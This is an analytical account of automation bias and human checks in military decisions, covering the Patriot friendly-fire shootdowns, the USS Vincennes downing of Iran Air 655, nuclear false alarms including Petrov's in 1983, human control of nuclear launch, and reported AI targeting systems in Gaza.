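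Dobos and colleagues describe a similar motive in war. An officer who expects to feel guilty after a bad decision may follow the machine because doing so will be easier to live with if civilians die. This could make officers who take killing seriously more likely to defer to the machine. This is a conjecture, because their experiment did not measure how responsible participants felt.

The cheating and money experiments are weak evidence about attack decisions. Their participants used the machine for personal gain, but an officer usually gains nothing by killing the wrong person. Officers under pressure to meet a quota are more like the participants, because approving even a doubtful target benefits them. Participants also gave instructions to a machine, while officers using decision support mostly receive its recommendations.

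Over time, people may also lose the ability to make moral decisions through lack of practice. Dobos and colleagues discuss this effect, which the philosopher Shannon Vallor calls "moral deskilling". An officer who relies on software for hundreds of routine strikes may be less able to judge an unusual one. Even the three-month American study, which measured how advice changed the cadets' choices, did not test whether their judgment had got worse.

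To test whether responsibility affects how often officers check a machine's recommendations, researchers would have to vary how responsible the officers feel while keeping the advice the same. They could tell half the officers that each must personally explain every strike, and tell the others that a senior commander will answer for all of them. They would give both groups the same mixture of right and wrong recommendations and count how often each officer opened the original pictures before approving. If each officer made only one decision, and 60 per cent of one group and 50 per cent of the other opened the pictures, the study would need nearly 400 officers in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Having each officer make several decisions would reduce that number, but officers would need enough time between decisions to choose whether to check.

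## Investigations of the Patriot and Vincennes shootdowns

Unlike participants in experiments, crews operating air-defence systems in combat know that their decisions can kill people. The crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down a civilian airliner in 1988, and American Patriot crews shot down friendly aircraft in the Iraq war of 2003. The Patriot crews acted on wrong classifications by their system, whereas the Vincennes crew made wrong reports even though their system's data were mostly right.

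### The British Tornado

On 22 March 2003, two British Tornado jets were returning to Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. At 23:48 GMT, nearly 3 a.m. local time, a Patriot missile destroyed the second jet and killed its pilot and navigator. A summary of the British inquiry, the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), describes the events in order but gives a time only for the last one.

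The problem probably began before the Patriot crew saw anything, with a fault in the Tornado's identification equipment, which should answer electronic queries from friendly forces. Ground staff had checked the equipment and found it working, and the navigator checked the switches during the flight. But the inquiry found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any query during the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure that set off no warning in the cockpit. The Tornado's crew therefore had no reason to use the procedure for returning with broken identification equipment.

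The Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles. As the Tornado began its descent, at about 18,000 feet, the crew's screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals, heading straight at them. The crew queried the track and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

The crew counted the same evidence twice when it took the missing reply as confirmation of the symbol, because Patriot's computer already classified missiles partly by their failure to answer queries. A missing reply was also weak evidence. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, the encrypted identification system "performed very poorly" in the war, as it had in many exercises.

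The crew had few other ways to check whether the aircraft was friendly. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it. Loading it might not have helped, because a power failure could have stopped the aircraft from sending either code. The crew could have asked headquarters, but the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so messages had to go by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought a fuller picture of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise a friendly aircraft with faulty equipment.

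The crew could also have waited, since the Tornado's path was about to change and the computer would then probably have reclassified it. But a crew that believed the symbol would have thought waiting put their lives at risk, so waiting is easier to recommend in hindsight.

The inquiry also criticised the computer's settings for covering anti-radiation missiles from around the world instead of only those Iraq might have. The settings were so broad that they included a jet descending to land. The crew had trained on similarly general threats and had little practice spotting false alarms.

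### The F/A-18 and the F-16

After the Tornado incident, commanders wanted a second look before any Patriot fired. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could leave a launcher until somebody made it ready. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, describes how this precaution failed in early April. Hawley, a US Army engineering psychologist, had worked with Patriot for more than 35 years. His account gives the sequence but no clock times:

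1. Electromagnetic interference produced a false radar track, which the system reported as a ballistic missile.
2. The tactical director, who coordinated several batteries from battalion headquarters, told them, "Bring your launchers to ready."
3. The batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired.
4. Near the expected target, the interceptor turned on its own seeker. There was no missile to find, but there was a US Navy F/A-18, and the interceptor destroyed it and killed the pilot.

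The tactical director meant only to prepare to fire. Hawley thinks the director either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot what the order would lead to. Checking the mode first would have prevented the launch. The standby rule had in effect put a person back in the loop, because no missile could launch without an order to ready the launchers. But the director did not realise that this order was the approval to fire.

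An operator could still have aborted the interceptor in flight. An Army board decided that there was enough evidence at the time to do so, and recommended a reprimand for the tactical director. Hawley considers this unfair, and doubts that the launch crew, who had fired at what the system identified as a missile, knew they had hit an F/A-18.

Between the two shootdowns, an American F-16 attacked a Patriot radar. According to the Defense Science Board, the pilot believed the battery was an enemy missile system. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* adds that the Patriot had first mistakenly tracked the fighter. Neither source describes what the pilot's instruments showed, so it is unclear whether the pilot trusted a machine too much. But the incident fits the Board's wider criticism that American air-defence systems did not share a common picture of who was where,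 and that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone".

### How Patriot crews learned to trust the system

The British inquiry found that the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The Defense Science Board thought this approach suited heavy missile attacks but not the war in Iraq. In 30 days, Patriots engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties.

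That ratio makes even a very low error rate dangerous. Hawley counts only 11 engagements in all, so the two shootdowns mean that nearly one in five was against a friendly aircraft, even though the rate across 41,000 sorties was only one in 20,500. With up to 62 Patriot units deployed, many aircraft would also have passed several of them, and the Board estimated there could have been millions of chances to misidentify an aircraft.

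Hawley traces the mismatch to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot's automatic mode was based on Safeguard's logic. At that altitude, little else could be mistaken for a missile, and Safeguard was meant for a war in which almost any risk seemed acceptable. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft, but its automatic mode still gave operators few chances to influence an engagement.

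Hawley believes that Patriot's use against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991 made the Army overconfident, although there were already anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. The Army then assigned less experienced crews to Patriot and cut their training. The remaining training consisted largely of drills that crews could pass without learning when to question the computer. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

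Trusting the system less would also have carried risks. The Board judged that eight of the nine engagements against actual missiles succeeded and that the ninth probably did. Hawley accepts that a large missile attack could overwhelm people who insisted on approving each shot. After the F/A-18 incident, the Air Force stopped Patriots from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. A ballistic missile often leaves too little time to ask for permission, but no more arrived, so the new rule was not tested.

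### Seven minutes on USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, during the Iran-Iraq War, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz. Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a routine trip to Dubai, took off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airport that airliners shared with the Iranian air force. The Vincennes shot it down about seven minutes later, killing all 290 people on board.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry, which the US Department of Defense published as *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). His team compared the *Vincennes* crew's testimony with tapes from the ship's Aegis system. Distances below are in nautical miles.

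| Time (GMT) | What Aegis recorded | What the crew said or did |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 miles away, 900 feet, answering with an ordinary air-traffic code | An operator labelled the aircraft "unknown assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet | The identification supervisor reported a military code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The ship told headquarters that it would fire on an F-14 at 20 miles unless it turned away |
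| 06:52 | 22 miles, 9,200 feet | Captain Will Rogers let the aircraft pass 20 miles without firing |
| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | The captain's air-warfare adviser heard repeated reports that the aircraft was descending |
| 06:54 | 12 miles, 12,370 feet | Rogers turned the firing key five seconds into the minute |
| 06:54:43 | 8 miles, 13,500 feet | The first missile hit |

The airliner climbed throughout. Rogers decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after learning of a possible threat, and he had spent much of that time dealing with the gunboats. One of the ship's two guns had jammed, and the ship had turned hard at 30 knots to aim the other, throwing books and equipment to the floor of the control room.

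At 06:51 an officer had jumped up and called out that the aircraft might be a commercial one. Rogers raised a hand to show he had heard. The Vincennes also sent eight warnings, five on a military frequency that airliners were not expected to answer and three on the international emergency frequency. A nearby frigate, USS Sides, sent one more on the emergency frequency. The investigators thought the pilots were probably too busy with air traffic control to monitor the emergency channel, so the failure to reply, as with the Tornado, had an innocent explanation.

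### Why the crew's reports differed from the data

The F-14 report came from an identification signal that the airliner probably never sent. The supervisor reported a code in what the Navy calls Mode II, which is military, but the airliner's equipment answered in Mode III, which civil and military aircraft both use. Operators at this console had to aim the equipment at a particular distance to query an aircraft, and the aim did not follow the aircraft as it moved. The supervisor left the aim near Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. Unusual atmospheric conditions were carrying signals much farther than normal, so a military aircraft on the ground could have answered.

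The reading appeared on a separate indicator that did not tie it to a particular track. Aegis's main tracking system, which queried every aircraft once a minute, recorded only the Mode III code. But after someone said "F-14" over the internal voice circuit, others repeated it, and an operator added the label to one of the large screens.

The airliner's track number also changed. The Vincennes first assigned it 4474, but USS Sides assigned it 4131, and the ships' computers correctly settled on 4131. Three minutes later, a British warship assigned 4474 to a friendly aircraft more than 100 miles away. The airliner was flying at about 380 knots. An operator on the Vincennes called up 4474 for five seconds and would have seen the friendly aircraft's speed of 448 knots, close to the 445 knots that the identification supervisor later remembered.

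The match may be a coincidence. The distant aircraft was above 11,000 feet, so it does not explain reports of a much lower one. The investigators ruled out a mix-up between the ships' tracks because no two aircraft had used track number 4131 at the same time, but a person could still have looked up the old number.

The false reports that the aircraft was descending are harder to explain. The large screens in front of Rogers could show an aircraft's position, course and speed but not its live altitude. Altitude appeared as a number on smaller displays, and someone had to compare successive readings to tell whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. The tactical information coordinator, worried that the gun battle was distracting the captain, called out updates whenever the circuit was free.

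The investigators suggested that the coordinator had given only distances, which others took for altitudes, or had misread one as the other. General George Crist, who reviewed the findings, wrote that the crew had reported a descent of 1,000 feet per mile. This supports the suggestion, because a listener who took "eleven, ten, nine" miles for thousands of feet would infer exactly that rate. However, some operators remembered seeing a descent themselves, so a mishearing cannot explain all the reports.

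The crew also expected an attack. Iran had moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas eight days earlier, and intelligence reports had warned of trouble over the American holiday weekend. Iranian fighters had flown during a naval battle in April. Over the previous month, American ships in the area had challenged aircraft 150 times, and 125 of those challenges went to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners.

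Those figures covered only the aircraft that ships had chosen to challenge. Airlines had scheduled ten flights from Bandar Abbas that day, whereas F-14s had flown about one patrol a day in the preceding week. But the airliner took off late, at 06:47, and on three of the previous four days an F-14 patrol had begun at 07:00. The identification supervisor checked the airline schedule, which gave the airliner's departure time as 06:20.

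Navy medical experts called what followed "scenario fulfillment", meaning that people who are sure of a story unconsciously distort new information to fit it. This diagnosis is plausible, but they made it afterwards. It helps explain why people could keep believing a mistaken report despite contrary data, but it is less helpful in explaining where the report came from.

The crew of USS Sides, which did not have Aegis, tracked the same aircraft without making the mistake. Two of the ship's operators judged from the aircraft's code that it was a pilgrimage flight, and the captain decided it was no threat. Their task was easier because the aircraft was not heading for their ship and they were not in a gun battle. Still, their judgment shows that a calmer crew could avoid the mistake using the ordinary data.

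### Whether Aegis identified an airliner

Early coverage of the Vincennes inquiry, such as Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines*, blamed the crew rather than the machine. Kahn and colleagues later cited Aegis as an example of harm from bias against automation, in contrast to Patriot. Some accounts go further and claim that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner and the crew rejected the identification.

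The investigation does not support that claim. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out in his review that Aegis did not identify types of aircraft. It also could not show operators how large the aircraft was. People assigned both labels, "unknown assumed enemy" and "F-14", so anyone who trusted the identity on the screen would have been misled.

Aegis correctly recorded the airliner's climb, speed and Mode III code. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data. Rogers relied on spoken reports from his adviser, who relied on spoken reports from the operators. According to Crist, the adviser could have seen the climb on the console directly in front of him but did not check. There is little sign that the officers closest to the decision saw the altitude and disbelieved it.

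In the F-14 report, the supervisor believed a reading from the ship's own equipment but attached it to the wrong aircraft. The crew trusted that one machine reading too much and overlooked better ones, which does not fit a bias against automation.

It is also uncertain how much the mistakes mattered. Crowe thought Rogers would probably have fired anyway, because an unidentified aircraft was approaching from a military airfield during a battle and not answering. Crist thought the report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Crist's view seems more likely, because Rogers had already held fire at 20 miles for lack of electronic evidence of an attack. A report that the aircraft was climbing might have made him wait longer.

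### Sorting the causes

Most of the causes fit researchers' categories, although several fit more than one. The table gives the best match for each cause.

| Incident | Cause | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Tornado | The crew accepted the missile symbol | Automation bias |
| Tornado | The crew had not practised spotting false alarms | Training |
| Tornado | Broad missile criteria and firing rules covered a descending jet | Doctrine |
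| Tornado | The battery operated without proper links to headquarters | Doctrine |
| F/A-18 | The director readied launchers without realising that they would fire | Takeover surprise |
| F/A-18 | Batteries stayed in automatic mode after the first shootdown | Doctrine |
| Vincennes | The identification equipment kept listening to the airport | Poor display |
| Vincennes | The supervisor gave a stray military code to the airliner | Automation bias |
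| Vincennes | Large screens did not show altitude | Poor display |
| Vincennes | The adviser passed on the descent without checking it | Training |
| Vincennes | Orders labelled every track from Iran an assumed enemy | Doctrine |

A few causes fit none of these. The Tornado's broken identification equipment and the false missile track that preceded the Patriot launch against the F/A-18 were technical faults. Fear, noise and the gun battle also affected the Vincennes crew, and would have done so even if their displays had been well designed.

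The Tornado shootdown is the clearest case of automation bias, but the Patriot crew's decision to fire was less irrational than that term implies. They had a minute to decide, faced a plausible threat to their own lives, and had been trained to believe the computer. Most of the errors that led to the shot had been made before they looked at the screen.

Takeover surprise describes the F/A-18 shootdown best. The tactical director changed one setting without correctly understanding what the machine would do next, much as airline pilots lose track of a flight computer's mode. The term fits the Vincennes shootdown less well. Rogers came late to the air picture, as people do in takeover experiments, but he took over from colleagues rather than a machine.

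Rogers had changed the staffing so that his best air-warfare officer sat beside him. That officer also had to keep headquarters informed by radio, while a less experienced officer took over the usual air-defence post. The replacement made so many mistakes in authorising the missiles that another operator pressed the same request button more than 20 times. Crist concluded that the change had removed a check on the operators' reports. Three other crew members supported the coordinator's belief that the aircraft was descending, but Crowe noted that they might not have formed it independently.

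Patriot crews therefore needed a reason to doubt their system, while officers on the Vincennes needed to check the data their system displayed. An instruction to trust computers less might have saved the Tornado without helping the airliner. In both cases, a person had the authority to stop the attack but lacked the information or time to see why they should.

### Missing successes and hindsight

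Accident reports leave out the times when the same arrangement worked. Suppose Patriot crews had rejected 200 false missile symbols before accepting the one for the Tornado, which would suggest a fairly reliable check that failed once. If the Tornado's symbol was the first false one they had seen, the check had never worked. The public reports on the shootdowns would look much the same in either case.

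The Vincennes investigation gives a better idea of the traffic, but not of the crews' decisions. At least 1,775 commercial flights passed through one control centre in the region in a single week, so ships let nearly all airliners pass, but most were never candidates for an attack. It would be more useful to know how often a crew first took an airliner for a threat and then corrected the mistake.

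Near misses can also provide evidence, though few are investigated. In June 1988, the frigate USS Halyburton repeatedly challenged aircraft near Dubai. A British Airways flight turned as the ship directed and almost collided with another civilian aircraft. Nobody died, so the Vincennes report covers the incident in only a few lines, but it shows that even a warning meant to prevent a shootdown could endanger an airliner.

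Knowing the outcome also makes the right clue look obvious. Crist wrote that a quick look at one console would have shown that the airliner was climbing. He was right, but the adviser did not know that altitude would be the reading that mattered, and was also reporting on two battles to headquarters. The Army board's criticism of the tactical director has the same weakness. Investigators can judge a proposed check fairly only if they ask how many other checks the crew would have had to make in the same minute.

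Memories can also change. Several people on the Vincennes remembered the airliner being at about 7,800 feet when the ship fired or the missiles hit. Aegis recorded that altitude about 33 seconds after impact, while the aircraft was falling into the sea. The ship's report that day said the plane was at 7,800 feet and descending, and the Pentagon's first public account said it had been diving from between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. Without the Aegis tapes, this false account might have become the official one.

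The Vincennes tapes did not record which displays Rogers and his adviser had called up, so it is impossible to tell from them whether either man ever had the correct altitude in front of him. For Patriot, the Defense Science Board admitted that there was often too little data to determine exact causes, and its full report is secret.

The people judging these incidents also had their own interests. The Pentagon investigated its own crew, found no negligence and put much of the blame on Iran. It also ordered that one officer's administrative censure be withdrawn. *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported that officials still planned to change the Aegis displays, which suggests that they did not think the crew was the only problem.

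Hawley is less open to the charge of hindsight because he had warned about Patriot's automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper. A specialist on the Army's investigation told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened. But Hawley himself says that researchers can predict the kinds of errors people will make far better than when or how often they will make them. Researchers can correctly warn that crews will sometimes trust a machine too much without knowing whether this will happen once in ten alarms or once in a thousand. To estimate that rate, investigators would need to study the false alarms that people caught as carefully as those that led to deaths. Some of the best-documented false alarms that people caught were warnings of nuclear attack.

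## False warnings of nuclear attack

Officers who watch for a nuclear attack, like Patriot crews, have to decide whether a warning on a screen is real. The American records of nuclear warnings include a count of alarms that people recognized as false, which the Patriot investigations lack. From January 1979 to June 1980, officers held 147 conferences about signals that might have been missiles heading for North America, according to *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), a report by Senators Hart and Goldwater. Four alarms led to a conference of more senior officers, and none led to the final kind of conference, which includes the president.

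NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air-defence command, ran the warning system from inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. Satellites scanned for the heat of rocket engines, and radars tracked the missiles. NORAD's computers analysed the data and sent the results to the Pentagon, a backup centre in Maryland and the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. These three command posts also received data directly from the satellites and some of the radars, so they could check NORAD's results.

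### A test attack on live screens

On 9 November 1979, a simulated attack meant to test NORAD's computers appeared on the live warning screens. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, described the alarm to President Jimmy Carter in a memorandum attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). NORAD's display showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, says the screens showed 1,400 missiles of all kinds.

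A land-based Soviet missile would have taken about 30 minutes to arrive, and a submarine-launched one would have taken less. Officers compared their screens with data from the satellites and radars, which were working normally and showed no launches. Staff at SAC and the Pentagon noticed the mismatch within a minute, and senior officers judged the warning false in less than six minutes. (The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes.) By then, ten fighters were taking off, as was the president's airborne command post, without the president on board.

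The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) quotes a more frightening account by Robert Gates, who later became defence secretary. In Gates's account, William Odom, a White House military aide, woke President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at 3 a.m. to report 250 missiles, then called again to report 2,200. Carter would have had three to seven minutes to order retaliation. Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning him when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no missiles.

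Gates connected this incident with the November alarm, but Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* puts that alarm shortly before 9 a.m. The hour of the incident better fits an alarm on 3 June 1980. Odom also monitored that night's conference call, so Gates may have had the wrong alarm in mind.

Brown told Carter that new rules on connecting test computers had made a repeat impossible. Four months later, test data entered the system as real on two consecutive days, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980). In one case, an operator in Australia had put a switch in the wrong position. Staff recognised both errors quickly, and no forces reacted.

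### A chip that turned zeros into twos

At 2.26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, SAC's screen showed two submarine-launched missiles, and the number soon jumped to 200. SAC telephoned NORAD, whose officers saw no missiles, but within two minutes SAC ordered its bomber crews to start their engines anyway, because aircraft on the ground would have had very little time to escape a real attack.

According to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), SAC's screen showed 2,020 land-based missiles six minutes after the first warning. After 12 minutes, the Pentagon's screen showed 200 missiles, and then 220 that had supposedly already landed.

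Hart and Goldwater list three reasons the crews disbelieved the warning within minutes. The satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the sequence of a real attack, and different command posts saw different numbers. The alert lasted about half an hour.

NORAD tested its communication lines by constantly sending messages in the same format as a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. A failing 46-cent chip replaced some of the zeros with twos at random. NORAD's own screen showed no missiles because it received its data by another route, and its staff had no display of what they were sending to everyone else. On 6 June, engineers reproduced the fault while looking for its cause, and bomber crews started their engines again. A software check installed after the first alarm had failed to catch the error.

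Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war, because people had corrected the machine's error. They were less sure that the same crews could have recognised a real attack if stray data had come first. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose criticism the National Security Archive summarises, argued that the alarms could have been more dangerous if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests. The worry was realistic, because a Soviet submarine exercise in March 1980 had included four missile launches, one of which seemed at first to threaten the United States. If the chip had failed that day, the satellites would have shown real launches alongside the false data.

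### Petrov's five missiles

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite reported a missile launch from the United States, then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command at Serpukhov-15, the centre near Moscow that monitored the satellites. The computer gave the warning the highest reliability rating.

Petrov checked readings from other satellites, which matched, according to Chatham House, a London institute for international affairs. His staff could not confirm the launches visually because of poor weather. Chatham House estimates 8 to 15 minutes for such checks, but Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* reports that he decided in under five. He reported a false alarm.

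Petrov had several reasons to doubt the warning. His training had taught him to expect hundreds of missiles in a surprise attack, not five. He had spent weeks debugging the main computer and knew the system had flaws, and the top reliability rating seemed too good for the conditions. He also cited the silence of the ground radars, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018). That was weak evidence so early on, because the radars would have shown nothing at first even in a real attack. They could give at most 15 minutes' warning, while satellites could give about 30. Petrov later put the odds of a real attack at 50/50. He told a reporter he had been "not even close to 100 percent" sure, according to the Sun Journal.

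Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) explain in *False alarm, nuclear danger* that the satellite had probably seen sunlight reflected from high clouds above missile silos in Montana. Soviet engineers had chosen a shallow viewing angle to reduce reflections, but near the equinox the sun, clouds and satellite lined up so that the clouds acted like mirrors.

Accounts differ on what Petrov did with the alarm. Forden writes that he refused to pass it to his superiors, but according to the newspaper interview, he telephoned them to say it was false. Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, says that the computer had already sent the alarm up the chain of command automatically. If so, Petrov's superiors already had the warning, and his contribution was to tell them not to believe it.

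In *Did Stanislav Petrov save the world in 1983?* (Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, 2022), Podvig also doubts that Petrov prevented a war. At least three levels of command stood between Petrov and a decision. Podvig argues that those above him would at most have issued a preliminary command, which prepared the forces to retaliate, and would not have launched anything before nuclear weapons exploded on Soviet soil. Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command, thought the Soviet system was on a hair trigger in autumn 1983 and ready to retaliate very quickly, according to Bright Star Sound's *Skepticism*.

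Podvig has the better evidence about procedure. In *Russian Early-Warning System and Danger of Inadvertent Launch* (Podvig, 2003), he points out that the satellites could not detect launches from submarines and that the radars did not cover some northern approaches, so the system was a poor basis for launching on warning. But frightened leaders might not have followed procedure, and Podvig accepts that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the attack.

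Petrov's best argument for doubting the warning was that nobody starts a war with five missiles. It worked partly because of the weather, since more clouds in the right places could have made the system report hundreds of launches. The American test scenario of 1979 showed a massive attack, so an officer in Colorado who applied the same rule would have believed the attack was real.

### How much an alarm should count

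Even a very good sensor gives mostly false alarms if attacks are rare enough. Suppose the chance of an attack on a given day is 1 in 100,000. A sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. Over 100 million such days, there would be 1,000 attacks, of which the sensor would detect 990, and about 100,000 false alarms. The chance that an alarm means an attack is therefore

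990 / (990 + 100,000) ≈ 1 per cent

Suppose there is a second sensor with the same error rates, and its mistakes are independent of the first one's. Both sensors would detect about 980 of the 1,000 attacks, but they would give false alarms together on only about 100 days. If both report an attack, the chance that it is real is 980 / (980 + 100), or about 91 per cent. If only the first reports an attack and the second is working, the chance falls to about 1 in 10,000. The American crews were in roughly this position, so they had good reason to trust the satellites, which had detected no attack, over the screens that showed one.

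These figures depend on how likely an attack was before the alarm. If the chance were 1 in 1,000, as someone might believe in a severe crisis, a single alarm from this sensor would raise it to 50 per cent, which matches Petrov's guess of 50/50.

Agreement between two sensors is much weaker evidence of an attack if the same fault can affect both. In the table, each sensor still gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000, but some of those alarms have causes that also set off the other sensor.

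| Share of false alarms with a common cause | Chance of attack when both sensors report one |
|---|---|
| None | 91 per cent |
| 1 in 100 | 47 per cent |
| 1 in 10 | 9 per cent |

Several false warnings can share a cause, such as a piece of software, a stream of data or a physical effect. In June 1980, a chip in one small computer at NORAD sent false warnings to three command posts at different times. Had it sent the same wrong number to all three at once, the warnings would have seemed to confirm one another. The Soviet satellites whose data matched Petrov's first warning were of the same design. The Soviet Union later added a satellite that viewed the missile fields from a very different angle, so sunlight was unlikely to cause false readings from both angles at once. American designers used both radar and heat sensors because a cloud that resembles a rocket's flame to a heat sensor does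 not resemble a missile on radar.

A false alarm in one country can also set off an alert in another. In 1980, journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see American forces going on alert and raise their own alert in response. American officers might then take the Soviet alert as confirmation of the original warning, even though their own false alarm had caused it. A Pentagon official could say only that he hoped Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

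Uncertain warnings are less dangerous to a country that expects enough of its weapons to survive a first strike, because it can hold its fire until it is certain. Podvig believes the Soviet Union intended to do this. By 1979, the American war plan included a new option to launch land-based missiles during an attack, before they were destroyed. Odom objected that year that warning systems were "just not good enough" for this, according to the National Security Archive (2019). If a president launched when 91 per cent certain that an attack was real, there would still be a 9 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war by mistake.

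Russia may find it harder today to get independent confirmation of an attack warning. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *Early warning* reported in March 2025 that the country seemed to have only three working warning satellites, and in December that they were "not in good shape".

### AI and human control of launch

AI could help an officer who doubts a warning to check it. It could compare a flash with thousands of known reflections, calculate where the sun was, and work out whether the radars should have detected anything yet. It could also have pointed out within seconds that no launches had been detected to match the 220 reported missiles. Officers have so little time that faster checks would be valuable.

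But nobody has data from a real nuclear missile attack, so engineers would have to train and test such software partly on simulations. The 1979 alarm came from a simulation, and software trained on similar scenarios might well have classified it as a clear case of a real attack. Only the separate satellite and radar data would have shown that the alarm was false.

AI could also hide the inconsistencies that made people suspicious of earlier warnings. If a program merges satellite and radar data into one assessment, an officer may see "attack, 96 per cent" instead of one screen showing missiles and another showing none. A high confidence rating is little protection against a false alarm. In October 1979, an American radar reported "with high confidence" that a missile would land off Oregon, according to Odom's *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979). It had detected part of an old rocket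 in a low orbit. Petrov could question his computer's rating because he had worked on the system, but few duty officers will know a large AI model that well.

After June 1980, SAC told its duty officer to compare NORAD's warnings, under most conditions, with data directly from the sensors before alerting the bombers. That comparison would be worth much less if the same AI model had processed both. The nuclear crisis games between language models do not show whether a model can recognise a false crisis, because they tested only how models respond to a crisis.

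Several nuclear states have promised to keep people in control of launch decisions. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States committed to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France joined it in making a similar pledge that year. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia had made no comparable public pledge by then.

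These are political statements, not treaties, and they differ in scope. The American wording covers the information that reaches the president, so it arguably applies to warning systems, whereas the statement by Biden and Xi covers only the decision. A president who had five minutes to act on a single AI assessment would satisfy the Biden-Xi statement. Perimeter, a Soviet system from the 1980s, might also satisfy it on paper because it kept people in the loop. If the leadership was out of contact and nuclear weapons were exploding, a few officers in a bunker could send launch orders to the country's missiles, but they had little opportunity to check anything.

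### Alarms that nobody lived to study

The fact that no recorded false alarm led to nuclear war is weak evidence that the risk was small. If one had led to a full nuclear exchange, there might be no declassified records of it and few historians alive to study it. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, lists five alarms in 1979 and 1980 that led to conferences of senior officers. Even if those five and Petrov's had each carried a one in ten risk of war, there would have been a 53 per cent chance that none of the six led to war (0.9⁶).

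Counting the safeguards that remained when each alarm ended is more informative. In the American cases, officers had not yet called the conference that includes the president. Petrov had several levels of command above him, although it is uncertain how they would have behaved. This comparison is limited because the Soviet alarm stayed secret until the 1990s, and before June 1980 NORAD kept no records of false data from its own computers. NORAD spokesmen thought such false data occurred two or three times a year.

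It is also unknown whether these officers would have recognised a real attack, because they never faced one. Everyone who doubted a warning was right, but an officer who dismissed every warning without checking it would also have been right.

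## Reports from Gaza and Iran

Historians can reconstruct the false nuclear alarms almost minute by minute from declassified records, but the equivalent records from Gaza and Iran are still secret. Most of what the public knows about machine-recommended targets in these wars comes from unnamed officers, official statements and reporters working with satellite pictures.

### Lavender and Gospel

According to Common Dreams, Israel has used an AI system called Gospel to pick out buildings to attack in Gaza, dozens in a single day, and another called Lavender to pick out people. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972, described the second system in detail for the first time. The account is based on testimony from six intelligence officers, according to a summary by Utrecht University.

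Lavender learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, such as their social media connections. It then gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, based on how many of these characteristics they shared. People with high scores became potential targets, as many as 37,000 at one point. Fortune (2024) reports that the training data included some civil defence workers, so the software may have learned to treat a rescue worker's habits as signs of a militant. Intelligence staff reportedly knew that Lavender was only 90 per cent accurate.

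That figure probably means that nine in ten people on the list were militants, which would make about 3,700 of the 37,000 names wrong. If it meant that Lavender had classified nine in ten of Gaza's roughly 2.2 million people correctly, about 220,000 would have been misclassified. Most of them would have been civilians wrongly listed, because Gaza had far fewer militants than that, and the list would have been much longer than 37,000.

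Early in the war, the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without thoroughly checking why the machine had chosen a name or examining the raw intelligence, according to Longreads (2024). One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male.

Such a check can catch very few mistakes, because a male civil defence worker would pass it just as a fighter would. If a tenth of the 3,700 wrong names belonged to women or girls, removing them would leave 3,330 wrong names out of 36,630, and the error rate would fall only from 10 to 9.1 per cent.

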